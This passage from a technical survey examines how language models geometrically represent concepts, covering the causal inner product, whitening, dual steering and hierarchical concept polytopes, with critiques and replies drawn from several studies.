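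The choice of D is a convention. A symmetric matrix M has d(d+1)/2 free entries and perpendicularity imposes d(d−1)/2 conditions, so d numbers remain free, or 4,096 in Llama 2. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. These numbers set the relative lengths of the basis concepts. Changing them keeps the basis concepts perpendicular but changes the angles between other directions. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71 if a step along either axis has the same length, but 0.32 if a step along the second axis is three times as long. The theory therefore gives a reason for the right angle between gender and language, but not for any particular degree of similarity between French⇒German and French⇒Spanish.

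The independence assumption can also fail. Suppose the model split "reine" into fragments, as Llama 2 does with "princess", so that only "king", "queen" and "roi" had their own vectors. No word would then be both French and female, and the formula would give a cosine of 0.5 between gender and language, even though people could still vary the two concepts freely. One missing word makes little difference among 32,000, but a vocabulary that is, say, 90% English might have systematic gaps.

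### How well the inner product works

Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product for every pair of their 27 concepts in Llama 2. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were mainly within groups of related concepts, such as the ten that involve verbs and the four pairs of languages. Capitalisation was also somewhat aligned with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. This may be because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns.

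In the same model, the ordinary inner product also made most separable pairs nearly perpendicular, which was better than expected. Park and colleagues suggest that the starting values of the weights, or some side effect of training, may tend to produce a fairly round cloud of word vectors. So training may make some coordinates more likely than others, even though the softmax leaves the choice free. But under the ordinary inner product, the direction from common to rare words was aligned with many unrelated concepts, and English⇒French was nearly perpendicular to French⇒German. The causal inner product corrected both problems. In the smaller model Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product gave a sensible pattern.

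They also checked that λ̄(W)·γ and λ̄(Z)·γ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary for separable concepts. This adds nothing to the first test, because when M is Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance of the two products is λ̄(W)ᵀ Cov(γ) λ̄(Z), which simplifies to the causal inner product γ̄(W)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄(Z).

Some later work, such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), treats an inner product near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable. But the definition guarantees only that separable concepts are perpendicular, not the converse. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space also tend to be nearly perpendicular, an objection the next section discusses.

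The choice of inner product has practical effects. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on a model's word vectors learned meaningful features when the vectors were first multiplied by Cov(γ)^(−1/2). This step, called whitening, turns the causal inner product into the Euclidean one. Without it, the features had no coherent meaning.

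However, whitening enlarges the directions in which the data vary least. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measured this in encoders, networks that summarise a whole input in one vector. The leading directions accounted for 66 to 69% of a vector's length before whitening and 9 to 27% afterwards, so the length of a whitened vector depends mostly on directions in which the inputs hardly differ. The study did not cover the word vectors of language models, but the same algebra applies to them. This is a reason to trust the causal inner product more for right angles than for lengths.

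*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) is the most extensive test. It examined whether whitening helps to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening with the covariance of the word vectors beat the baseline, the rotation that best aligns the two languages, in 50.3% of cases. Whitening with a fake covariance matrix that had the same variances but random directions beat it in 51.0%. The directions that the causal inner product picks out therefore made no measurable difference.

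This result is weaker evidence against the causal inner product than it seems. That inner product uses the inverse covariance for word vectors but the covariance itself for context vectors, so the squared length of a context vector λ is λᵀ Cov(γ) λ. Acharya and colleagues appear to have applied the rule for word vectors to activations. If so, their test does not use the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed for activations.

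Another of their findings fits the theory quite well. They scored each direction by whether it lies mainly where the word vectors vary a lot (positive) or a little (negative). Differences between the word vectors of concept pairs averaged about +0.07 in four models, against −0.10 for random word pairs. Concept directions computed from activations averaged −0.28 across all 17 models. The formula λ̄(W) = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄(W) predicts a contrast of this kind, because multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks high-variance components and enlarges low-variance ones. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because random directions in the same models also scored between −0.16 and −0.28. Concept directions scored lower than random ones in 13 of the 17 models.

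### Stating which changes are allowed

In their September 2026 paper, Yao and colleagues propose a more general remedy than a single inner product. They argue that anyone who makes a claim about representations should state which changes of coordinates leave it true. They consider three transformation groups.

| Group | Allowed changes | What the changes preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Any invertible matrix, and a shift | Parallelism, the dimension of a subspace, how subspaces intersect |
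| Similarity | Rotations, reflections, one overall change of scale, and a shift | All of these, plus angles, cosines between directions, nearest neighbours and the order of directions by variance |
| Isometry | Rotations, reflections and a shift | All of these, plus lengths, distances, the strength of a steering vector and the error of an autoencoder |

A claim is stronger when the group is larger, since it has to hold in more coordinate systems, but it can then involve fewer quantities. According to Yao and colleagues, a full statement of a claim specifies the group, the kind of object that represents the concept, the procedure that produces this object and the property the object is supposed to have. Two studies that differ in any of these may both be right without supporting each other, which is why Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims.

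The evidence for the hypothesis usually depends on more geometric structure than the hypothesis itself does. The usual versions of the hypothesis involve parallel differences, linear probes or sums of feature vectors, which need no inner product and survive any affine change of coordinates. The supporting experiments, however, usually report cosines or lengths. In a typical study, a researcher averages differences between activations, which is legitimate under affine changes, compares the result with another direction by its cosine, which requires the similarity group, and then chooses a steering strength by its length, which requires isometries. Unless someone shows otherwise, the study's overall conclusion holds only under isometries. Whitening changed what the autoencoders found for the same reason. Their training minimises ordinary squared distance, which only orthogonal matrices preserve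 for every vector.

The previous section gave an example of a probe and a steering vector that were equal in one coordinate system and different in another. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no fixed rule can turn probes into steering vectors consistently in all coordinate systems, unless it turns every probe into the zero vector. A consistent rule must assign to each probe w a steering vector that stays unchanged under every change of coordinates that leaves w unchanged. These changes can move any non-zero vector v with w·v = 0 to any other such vector. They can also add any such v to a vector u with w·u ≠ 0, so only the zero vector stays unchanged under all of them. The causal inner product avoids this problem because it uses Cov(γ), which is computed from the model's word vectors and changes when they do.

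The design of a network limits which group a researcher may choose. If a change to the weights alters a quantity but leaves the output the same for every input, that quantity is not a property of what the network computes. Attention is the clearest example. Each attention unit, or head, computes a query vector q at the current position and a key vector k at an earlier one. The dot product q·k is a score used to determine how much the head takes from the earlier position. Multiplying all keys by an invertible matrix and all queries by its inverse transpose leaves every score unchanged, just as with words and contexts. Suppose two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the query is (2, 3). The keys are perpendicular and the scores are 5 and −1. If we double the first coordinate of every key and halve that of every query, the keys become (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the query becomes (1, 3). The scores are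 still 5 and −1, but the cosine between the keys is now 0.6.

Many current models also rotate pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position in the text. This removes much of the freedom, but one can still scale each pair by its own factor, and that is enough to change cosines. The point matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys whose cosine with other keys is high. Two versions of a model that compute the same function could lead it to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, only that the angles explain why. In place of the cosine, they propose measuring the difference between two keys by the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. This quantity is the same in all equivalent versions, and it equals

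(k₁ − k₂)ᵀ E[qqᵀ] (k₁ − k₂),

where E[qqᵀ] is the average of the matrix qqᵀ over the queries that occur.

The residual stream allows less freedom in the choice of coordinates. Rotating it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, as the first section noted, but shearing it generally would change the behaviour, because current models usually divide an activation by its Euclidean length before each step. Cosines between directions in the middle layers may therefore be meaningful, but this does not show that they measure how related two concepts are.

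Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, but argue that these facts describe only one training run. To claim more, a researcher would have to show that the angles come out the same when training starts from different random values, which few studies do.

### Distances between predictions

Angles between concepts are only one use of geometry. One may also want to know how far apart two context vectors are, and here the predictions themselves suggest an answer. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, treat two context vectors as close if they produce similar probabilities for the next word. They measure similarity by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

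KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all words. It is zero when P and Q agree, and it becomes large when Q gives a low probability to words that are likely under P. It is not a distance in the sense of a metric space, because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ.

For the softmax, the divergence has a simple geometric form. Let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of the total that the softmax divides by:

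ψ(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ(y)).

This is the log-partition function. It is convex, which means that its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes. Its gradient, written φ(λ), is the average of all word vectors, weighted by their probabilities in that context. Since log P(y | λ) = λ·γ(y) − ψ(λ), averaging the difference between two such expressions gives

KL(P_λ‖P_λ′) = ψ(λ′) − ψ(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ).

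The right-hand side is a Bregman divergence, the height of the graph at λ′ above the tangent plane at λ.

If there are only two words, at 0 and 1 on a line, then λ is the log-odds of the second word and φ is its probability. Moving λ from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, with a divergence of 0.43, while moving λ from 2 to 4 raises it from 88% to 98%, with a divergence of 0.13. The two steps have equal length under every inner product, so no inner product can reproduce the divergence.

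For a small step δ, however, the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀ Cov[γ | λ] δ, where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the word vectors weighted by their probabilities at λ. This matrix is the Fisher information, and it defines a local inner product that varies with λ. In the two-word case it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the second word, so it falls from 0.25 at λ = 0 to about 0.02 at λ = 4.

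At λ = 0, every word has a score of zero, so all words are equally likely. The Fisher information there is the covariance of γ over a uniform vocabulary, the same Cov(γ) used in the causal inner product. For context vectors, the causal inner product is therefore the local inner product at λ = 0, applied to the whole space. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) offers the resulting length as one way to measure differences between activations, alongside ordinary length. The squared length of a difference is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the changes it makes to the words' scores. But on real text, a model almost never gives all 32,000 tokens equal probability. When it is confident about the next word, the Fisher information is close to zero in most directions and may be very different from Cov(γ).

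### Two kinds of straight line

If the differences between word vectors span the space, each λ corresponds to exactly one φ, so a context has two sets of coordinates. Park, Nief and colleagues call λ the primal coordinates and φ the dual coordinates. A straight line in one set is generally a curve in the other, so the straight line between two contexts in λ generally passes through different predictions than the straight line between them in φ.

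Suppose one context gives "Paris" 79%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 20%, and another gives "Paris" 1%, "Berlin" 79% and "the" 20%. Halfway along the primal line, each word's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its two original probabilities, which gives "Paris" and "Berlin" 23.5% each and "the" 53%. Halfway along the dual line, each word's probability is the average of the original two, which gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The primal midpoint therefore favours words that are plausible in both contexts, while the dual midpoint keeps words that are plausible in either. When the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, the softmax may be unable to produce the exact average, and the dual midpoint is then the closest prediction it can produce.

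This pattern appeared in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with pictures and also uses a softmax. A picture of a black-and-white dog was much more likely halfway along the primal line between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end.

### Dual steering

The usual way to steer with a probe β is to add a multiple of β to the context vector, which Park, Nief and colleagues call Euclidean steering. As Yao and colleagues also argue, this mixes two kinds of object. A probe belongs to the same space as the word vectors, and so does φ, which is an average of word vectors. Dual steering therefore adds the probe to φ:

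φ(λ_new) = φ(λ_old) + tβ.

Three words are enough to show the difference. We place "father" at (0, 0), "mother" at (1, 0) and "friend" at (1, 1), and take a context, such as "He is my", that gives them probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. The log-odds of "mother" against "father" equal the first coordinate of λ, so β = (1, 0) is an exact probe for gender. In each row of the table after the first, we add just enough to λ to make "mother" six times as likely as "father".

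| Change | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Add a multiple of (1, 0) to λ | 4% | 24% | 72% |
| Add a multiple of (1, −1) to λ | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| Add a multiple of (1, 0) to φ | 10% | 60% | 30% |

Euclidean steering mostly promotes "friend", which has the same first coordinate as "mother". The vector (1, −1) keeps the odds of "friend" against "father" at one to two, the kind of guarantee that the 2024 intervention theorem provides, but the probability of "friend" falls from 30% to 7%. Park, Nief and colleagues criticize the earlier method, which three of them had developed, because the odds between chosen words can stay fixed while the probabilities change a great deal. Dual steering moves 50 percentage points of probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged. *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*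 (2026), a dissertation in statistics at the University of Chicago, presents the causal inner product and dual steering as parts of one framework, although the table shows that preserving odds and preserving probabilities are different goals.

By the main theorem, if one of the context vectors at which the probe gives a chosen reading, β·λ = c, has the smallest divergence KL(P_old‖P_new) from the original prediction, then dual steering leads to it. To prove this, we use the Bregman formula, by which minimising the divergence is the same as minimising ψ(λ) − φ(λ_old)·λ. The gradient of this expression is φ(λ) − φ(λ_old). At a minimum subject to β·λ = c, the gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps β·λ fixed, so it must be a multiple of β.

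A small total change can still affect other concepts, so the theorem needs two more assumptions to show that the change is confined to the target concept. First, gender must separate from the rest of the prediction. The probability of "mother" is then the probability of a parent word times the probability of the female form (the female share), which is the same for every such pair, while neutral words such as "friend" have their own probabilities. Second, the probe's reading must completely determine the female share. Under these assumptions, the divergence splits into a part that depends on gender, which is the same for all candidates, and a part that depends on everything else, which dual steering minimizes.

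In a real model, adding β to φ can fail outright. Since φ is a weighted average of word vectors, it always lies in their convex hull, and a large step would take it outside, where no context vector corresponds to it. If only "father" and "uncle" have any appreciable probability, even a small step towards "mother" has this problem. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore take many small steps. At each one they solve

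(Cov[γ | λ] + αI) v = β

for v, with α = 0.005, and move λ a short way along v. The path is a curve in activation space; other ways of steering along curves come up in a later section. The added term αI makes the equation solvable, but it also brings back the ordinary inner product. When the model is very confident, the covariance is close to zero and v points almost along β, so the method begins as Euclidean steering and its path depends on the coordinates after all.

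The researchers tested dual steering on MetaCLIP-2 and on the last layer of Google's language model Gemma-3-4B. For Gemma, they collected over 300 pairs of tokens for four concepts: third-person, -ing and past forms of verbs, and English to French. They drew contexts from 10,000 web texts and kept those in which the three most likely next words were all on the same side of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. Each probe was the difference between the two sides' average λ or average φ over these contexts. They then steered until the target side had 99.99% of the probability within the pairs.

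Dual and Euclidean steering both reached the target, but dual steering kept the other predictions closer to the original on all three measures used: the total probability of the paired words, the divergence of the rest of the prediction and the ranking of words within it. In a context ending with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", whereas Euclidean steering moved much of it to unrelated words such as "to" along the way. When the researchers steered MetaCLIP-2 from cats to dogs, Euclidean steering ranked a picture of a cat with a dog first partway through.

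Dual steering did not always have the advantage. When the direction was the difference in average λ, Euclidean steering often preserved the rest of the prediction about as well, as measured by the divergence, though it still changed the ranking. This is not surprising, because a difference between context vectors is the right kind of object to add to a context vector, but not to φ. For the same reason, dual steering with this direction is no more coordinate-free than Euclidean steering.

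Dual steering is designed to minimise a divergence, so its success on measures of divergence mainly confirms that the approximations are adequate. The assumption about probes did not hold exactly. At the same probe reading, contexts steered by the dual method had lower odds of the target concept than natural contexts. The comparison also covered only Euclidean steering along the same probes, so it doesn't show how much better dual steering is than steering with Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄(W).

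The theorem covers only the next word. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to whole texts by rewarding a desired property and penalising the KL divergence from the unsteered model. This divergence is a sum with one term per token, and each term is an average over the texts that the steered model would write. The gradient of such an average is noisy to estimate, so the method replaces the sum with an approximation that has the same local geometry.

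Most steering happens in the middle layers, where activations do not directly define a softmax. One could still measure a small change there by its effect on the final prediction, pulling the Fisher information back through the remaining layers. Park, Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that does this for variational autoencoders, but leave the middle layers of language models to future research.

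## How categories and hierarchies are arranged

The definitions so far start from pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". Many concepts don't come in such pairs. For example, no word is the non-animal version of "dog". "Table", "Tuesday" and "quickly" differ from animals in unrelated ways, so no set of differences could define a direction for "is an animal". A direction found by other means would still have no particular length, because a steering direction works at any positive strength. Without lengths, one can't meaningfully add, subtract or average the representations of "animal", "mammal" and "dog", so one can't describe how they are arranged.

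Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) replace directions with vectors of definite length in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a sequel to the paper that introduced the causal inner product.

### Vectors with a length

An attribute such as "animal" corresponds to the set of all tokens that have it. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every mammal token is also an animal token. The contrast between "dog" and "cat" is subordinate to "mammal" because both are mammals. The contrast between "dog" and "eagle" is not subordinate to the contrast between mammals and birds, because a dog is a mammal and an eagle is a bird.

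Park and colleagues use whitened coordinates, in which the causal inner product is the ordinary one:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the average word vector. A vector v represents "animal" if adding it to any context makes an animal word more likely and leaves certain other concepts unchanged. These include the causally separable ones, as before, and now also every subordinate concept. A vector that made mammals more likely relative to birds would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

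The new condition gives the vector a length. Adding v to a context changes the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" by v·(g(cat) − g(dog)). The condition requires this change to be zero, so "cat" and "dog" have the same product with v. The same argument works for any two animal words and for any two non-animal words, so v·g(y) takes only two values over the vocabulary, the higher one for animal words. Shifting all word vectors together changes no prediction, so we can choose the origin that makes the lower value zero. Every animal word then has the same component along v, and Park and colleagues give v that length. A single origin works for all attributes if there are as many attributes as dimensions and their directions are linearly independent.

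The following model has four words and three dimensions, with v(animal) = (1, 0, 0), v(mammal) = (1, 1, 0) and v(dog) = (1, 1, √2).

| Word y | g(y) | Product with v(animal) | Product with v(mammal) | Product with v(dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, √2) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| cat | (1, 1, −√2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| parrot | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| table | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding v(animal) to a context raises the scores of "dog", "cat" and "parrot" by 1 each, so an animal becomes more likely but the odds among the three stay the same. Adding v(mammal) raises the scores of "dog" and "cat" by 2 each and does not change those of "parrot" and "table".

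No real model can meet these conditions exactly. Google's Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so an exact vector for "animal" would have to satisfy about 256,000 equations in 2,048 unknowns. Park and colleagues expect only that the products cluster around two well-separated values.

### Polytopes and right angles

Given a vector for each attribute, Park and colleagues define the shape of a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, as the convex hull of the values' vectors, which is a polytope. This definition gives a polytope for any list of attributes, even unrelated ones such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

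They also show that the polytope is a simplex if the values exclude one another and, for every way of dividing probability among them, some context produces that division. If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on one line, moving along it could not make "fish" more likely without also changing the odds of "mammal" against "bird". If the vectors form a triangle, moving towards "fish" at right angles to the side joining "mammal" and "bird" leaves those odds unchanged.

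If exact vectors exist, though, the condition on probabilities is unnecessary. A mammal word has a positive inner product with v(mammal) and zero inner product with v(bird) and v(fish), so v(mammal) can't be a linear combination of the other two. The vectors for mutually exclusive attributes therefore form a simplex, whatever the attributes mean. This result was a main theorem on the poster for an earlier version, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, but it is in an appendix of the final paper.

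The main theorem about hierarchies is that a parent's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and its own:

v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0.

The inner product of v(mammal) − v(animal) with a word's vector has one value for all mammals, another for all other animals, and zero for everything else. The difference therefore represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. Because this contrast is subordinate to "animal", adding v(animal) must not affect it, so the difference is perpendicular to v(animal) under the causal inner product.

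Applying the theorem twice splits the vector for "dog" into three perpendicular parts:

v(dog) = v(animal) + [v(mammal) − v(animal)] + [v(dog) − v(mammal)].

In the four-word model, these parts are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2). The first makes the next word an animal, the second selects mammals among the animals, and the third selects dogs among the mammals. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths add up (1 + 1 + 2 = 4), so more specific concepts have longer vectors. Contrasts at different levels are also perpendicular, such as the step from "plant" to "animal" and the step from "mammal" to "bird".

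Park and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders may have trouble separating the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" because the two overlap strongly (their cosine is 0.71 in the four-word model). A list containing the "animal" vector and the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors would carry the same information in perpendicular directions.

### The WordNet experiments

To test the theory, Park and colleagues took concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with specific terms under general ones. They kept every concept with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. This gave 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. They repeated the noun tests on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and got largely similar results.

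The simplest estimate of a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Park and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which starts from this average and gives less weight to directions in which the words' vectors differ. They set the concept vector's length to the component of the average along the resulting direction. Each concept has far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so they stabilised the covariance estimate with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

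First they checked whether such vectors exist. For each concept, they estimated the vector from 70% of its words, then measured the component of each held-out word's vector along it, as a fraction of the estimated vector's length. The theory predicts 1 for words that have the attribute and 0 for others. For most concepts, the values were near 1 for held-out words and near 0 for random words. When they randomly shuffled the vectors among the words, the values for held-out words also fell to about 0.

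Next they scaled the vector for a contrast to length 1, added it to a context, and computed the change in log-odds for each word pair. The table gives the average change over all word pairs, with the standard deviation.

| Contrast added | Change within that contrast | Subordinate contrast | Change within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
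| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The subordinate contrasts change little on average, but some individual pairs change substantially. A change of 1.22 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by more than three, so adding "animal" can noticeably favour a particular mammal over a particular reptile. The test is also less of an intervention than it sounds, because the change in log-odds is v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) in every context and so depends only on the word vectors. The added vectors were also estimated from all the words, with none held out.

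The test of the hierarchy theorem measured the cosine between v(parent) and v(child) − v(parent) for every concept. After whitening, the cosines were all close to zero, which was not the case under the ordinary inner product. This difference is consistent with the theory, but also with the possibility that whitening itself makes the vectors orthogonal.

### The same shapes from nonsense

That suspicion came from other researchers. In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) ran the published code on categories that should not have had this geometry. They had ChatGPT list words for six emotions, including joy, sadness and anger, and create five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each. One nonsense category included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories formed simplices just as the animal categories had,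 and their plots showed the same right angles. Joy also appeared perpendicular to sadness, although Golechha and Nandi had expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced Gemma's word vectors with random, untrained ones and still found polytopes and right angles for the animal categories. They concluded that the results are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimension.

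Their explanation partly relies on the extreme case of a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all word vectors perpendicular, and the theorem holds for any categories, including invented ones. Suppose that six tokens a to f have perpendicular vectors of length 1, that a, b and c are "bleggs", and that a alone is a "lant". The theorem requires the vector for "blegg" to have a product of zero with the difference between the "lant" and "blegg" vectors. The post uses the sum a + b + c for "blegg", which doesn't quite work, because its product with a − (a + b + c) is 1 − 3 = −2. Park and colleagues' rule for lengths instead gives the average (a + b + c)/3. Its product with a and its squared length are both ⅓, so its product with a − (a + b + c)/3 is zero.

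Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors perpendicular. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, because the cosine between two of them in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. This standard deviation is 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions and 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of many larger models. Two concepts would therefore be likely to have a cosine near zero even if their directions were random.

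Simplices arise even more easily. Five points form a simplex unless they all lie in an affine subspace of three or fewer dimensions, and five random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do. Golechha and colleagues add that a random vector almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of the others, so each new category adds a vertex.

### The reply and its controls

In a reply to the first post, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described those added in a later version of the paper, but disputed the result about emotions. The plot used the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, and nobody had estimated a vector for joy. When Park estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the same word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times what random directions would give.

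The vectors for "joy" and "sadness" are thus neither perpendicular nor opposite, and the theory does not require them to be opposite. The "joy" vector separates joy words from all other words, including "table". If the "sadness" vector pointed the opposite way, adding it would make joy words less likely relative to "table" as well as to sadness words. The difference between the two vectors represents the contrast between the emotions, and one can steer along it in either direction.

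One added control compares each child with a randomly chosen concept in place of its parent. The cosine between v(random) and v(child) − v(random) was far from zero, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. But this cosine has to be far from zero. Write c for the child and r for the random concept, and suppose that they are perpendicular, as random vectors nearly are. Then

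r·(c − r) = r·c − r·r ≈ −‖r‖²,

and dividing by the lengths of r and c − r gives −‖r‖ / √(‖c‖² + ‖r‖²). If c and r are equally long, this is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The subtraction puts a copy of −r into the difference, and the cosine detects it. Lee and colleagues make the same point in their survey, where they say that the contrast largely reduces to the fact that a random vector has a non-zero length.

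A true parent gives a cosine near zero because the child's vector contains the parent's. Park and colleagues show in an appendix that this also happens when the vectors carry no meaning. Suppose that all word vectors are random and independent, with squared length d, and that the child's words are a subset of the parent's N words. If each concept's vector is the average of its word vectors, the inner product of the child's and parent's vectors is about d/N, and so is the squared length of the parent's vector. The difference between child and parent is therefore nearly perpendicular to the parent. The right angles also remained in the experiment when the researchers shuffled the word vectors.

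Park and colleagues' last control removes this effect by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of words, so the child's sample is no longer part of the parent's. The original vectors kept their right angles, while the shuffled ones gave cosines of about −0.2. They conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

A short calculation explains the −0.2. With random vectors, the inner product of child and parent is still d/N on average, but the parent's squared length rises to d/(0.7N) because the average now covers fewer words. For a child with 40% of the parent's words, the cosine is −0.21. A vector estimated from shuffled words is entirely sampling noise, so it depends on which words are in the sample. The real model's vector for "animal" changes little from sample to sample because animal words have something in common.

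The control therefore distinguishes Gemma's real concepts from nonsense, but it detects the same property as the test on held-out words. If unseen animal words have a component of about 1 along v(animal), then so does the average mammal word. Subtracting v(animal) leaves a component of about zero in that direction, which produces the right angle. So the objection holds against treating the right angles and simplices as independent discoveries, but not against the finding that the words of most WordNet concepts share a component that carries over to unseen words. Shuffled vectors lack such a component. Golechha and colleagues' plots presumably show the same words that determined the vectors, in which case nonsense categories would look as tidy as real ones.

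Concepts that are close together in WordNet, such as "mammal" and "bird", also have similar vectors in Gemma. Shuffled vectors reproduce the similarity between parents and children but not between siblings, which become nearly perpendicular. The exact theory does not predict the similarity between siblings, although Park and colleagues say it does because both vectors contain v(animal). In the four-word model, v(mammal) = (1, 1, 0) and the vector for birds, (1, −1, 0), share that component but are perpendicular because their remaining parts point in opposite directions. More generally, the exact theory gives every bird word a product of zero with v(mammal), so the average bird word does too. The similarity in Gemma is therefore a departure from the exact theory, and better evidence of semantic structure than the right angles are. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from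 Word Co-occurrence* (2026) likewise argues that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not involve exactly perpendicular directions. It derives the geometry from which words appear near each other, as a later section explains.

Like the earlier method for word pairs, this one covers only the last layer and single-token words, so it can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), which gives this example, instead fits linear maps from a specific term's activation at one layer to the general term's activation at a later one.

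### Concepts as combinations of attributes

Each category in a tree has only one parent, so a penguin can't be placed under both birds and swimmers. WordNet allows a concept to have several parents, and Park and colleagues had to pick one in such cases. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes a geometry that allows these overlaps. It uses formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of which objects have which attributes. A concept is a set of objects together with a set of attributes, where the attributes are exactly those the objects share and the objects are exactly those with all the attributes. Concepts with more attributes contain fewer objects. For example, birds might have the attributes "has feathers" and "lays eggs", and the smaller set of birds of prey would also have "can hunt".

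In activation space, each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector u has the attribute if u·d ≥ τ. The points that satisfy this condition form a half-space, and a concept with several attributes is the intersection of their half-spaces. Any two concepts have a meet, the region that satisfies the attributes of both, and a join, the most specific concept that includes both, so the concepts form a lattice.

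Xiong proves that thresholded directions always produce a lattice, and notes that this is a standard result of formal concept analysis once the thresholds have turned the geometry into a yes/no table. The result holds for every such table, including one made from random directions. As with the simplices, finding a lattice is therefore not evidence about the model. Support for the hypothesis depends on whether the half-spaces match the attributes that objects actually have.

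To test this, Xiong took animals, plants, foods, events and cognitive concepts from WordNet, and had GPT-4o choose attributes for each domain and fill in the table. Each object's vector was the average of the last-layer activations for its synonyms, so the test could include objects with multi-token names, such as "German shepherd". Xiong estimated the attribute directions by discriminant analysis in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and scored the results with F1, which combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of true attributes found. A perfect match scores 100%.

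| Task | Random baseline | Baseline using averages | Fitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object have the attribute? | 45–50% | 50–68% | 70–83% |
| Is one concept a kind of the other? | 33–51% | 51–67% | 57–77% |

The second task measures the degree to which A is a kind of B by how highly A scores on the attributes that are strong in B. The fitted directions beat the averages in every case except plants in Mistral-7B, where they scored 57% against 61%. Scores were higher for physical domains than for abstract ones, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The results support the claim that many attributes correspond roughly to half-spaces, a form of the linear representation hypothesis, but errors are frequent enough that the recovered hierarchy is far from an exact lattice.

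The examples of meets and joins also call for caution. The join of "dog" and "wolf" gave sensible general terms, such as "predator", "animal" and "canine". The meet of "horse" and "zebra" gave "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra. A search for words similar to both "horse" and "zebra" might return a similar list.

### Families of languages

*When Language Representations Interact* applies Park and colleagues' framework to languages, which also form a hierarchy. It covers four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In all three models, the four languages of each family formed an approximate tetrahedron, roughly perpendicular to the vector for that family.

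The objection about nonsense categories applies to both results. Any four points that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron, and the researchers did not test random groups of words. The right angle may follow from nesting, because the words for "Germanic" include the words for each Germanic language. The researchers acknowledge that whitening in high dimensions can make concepts nearly perpendicular, so they look mainly at the pairs that are not.

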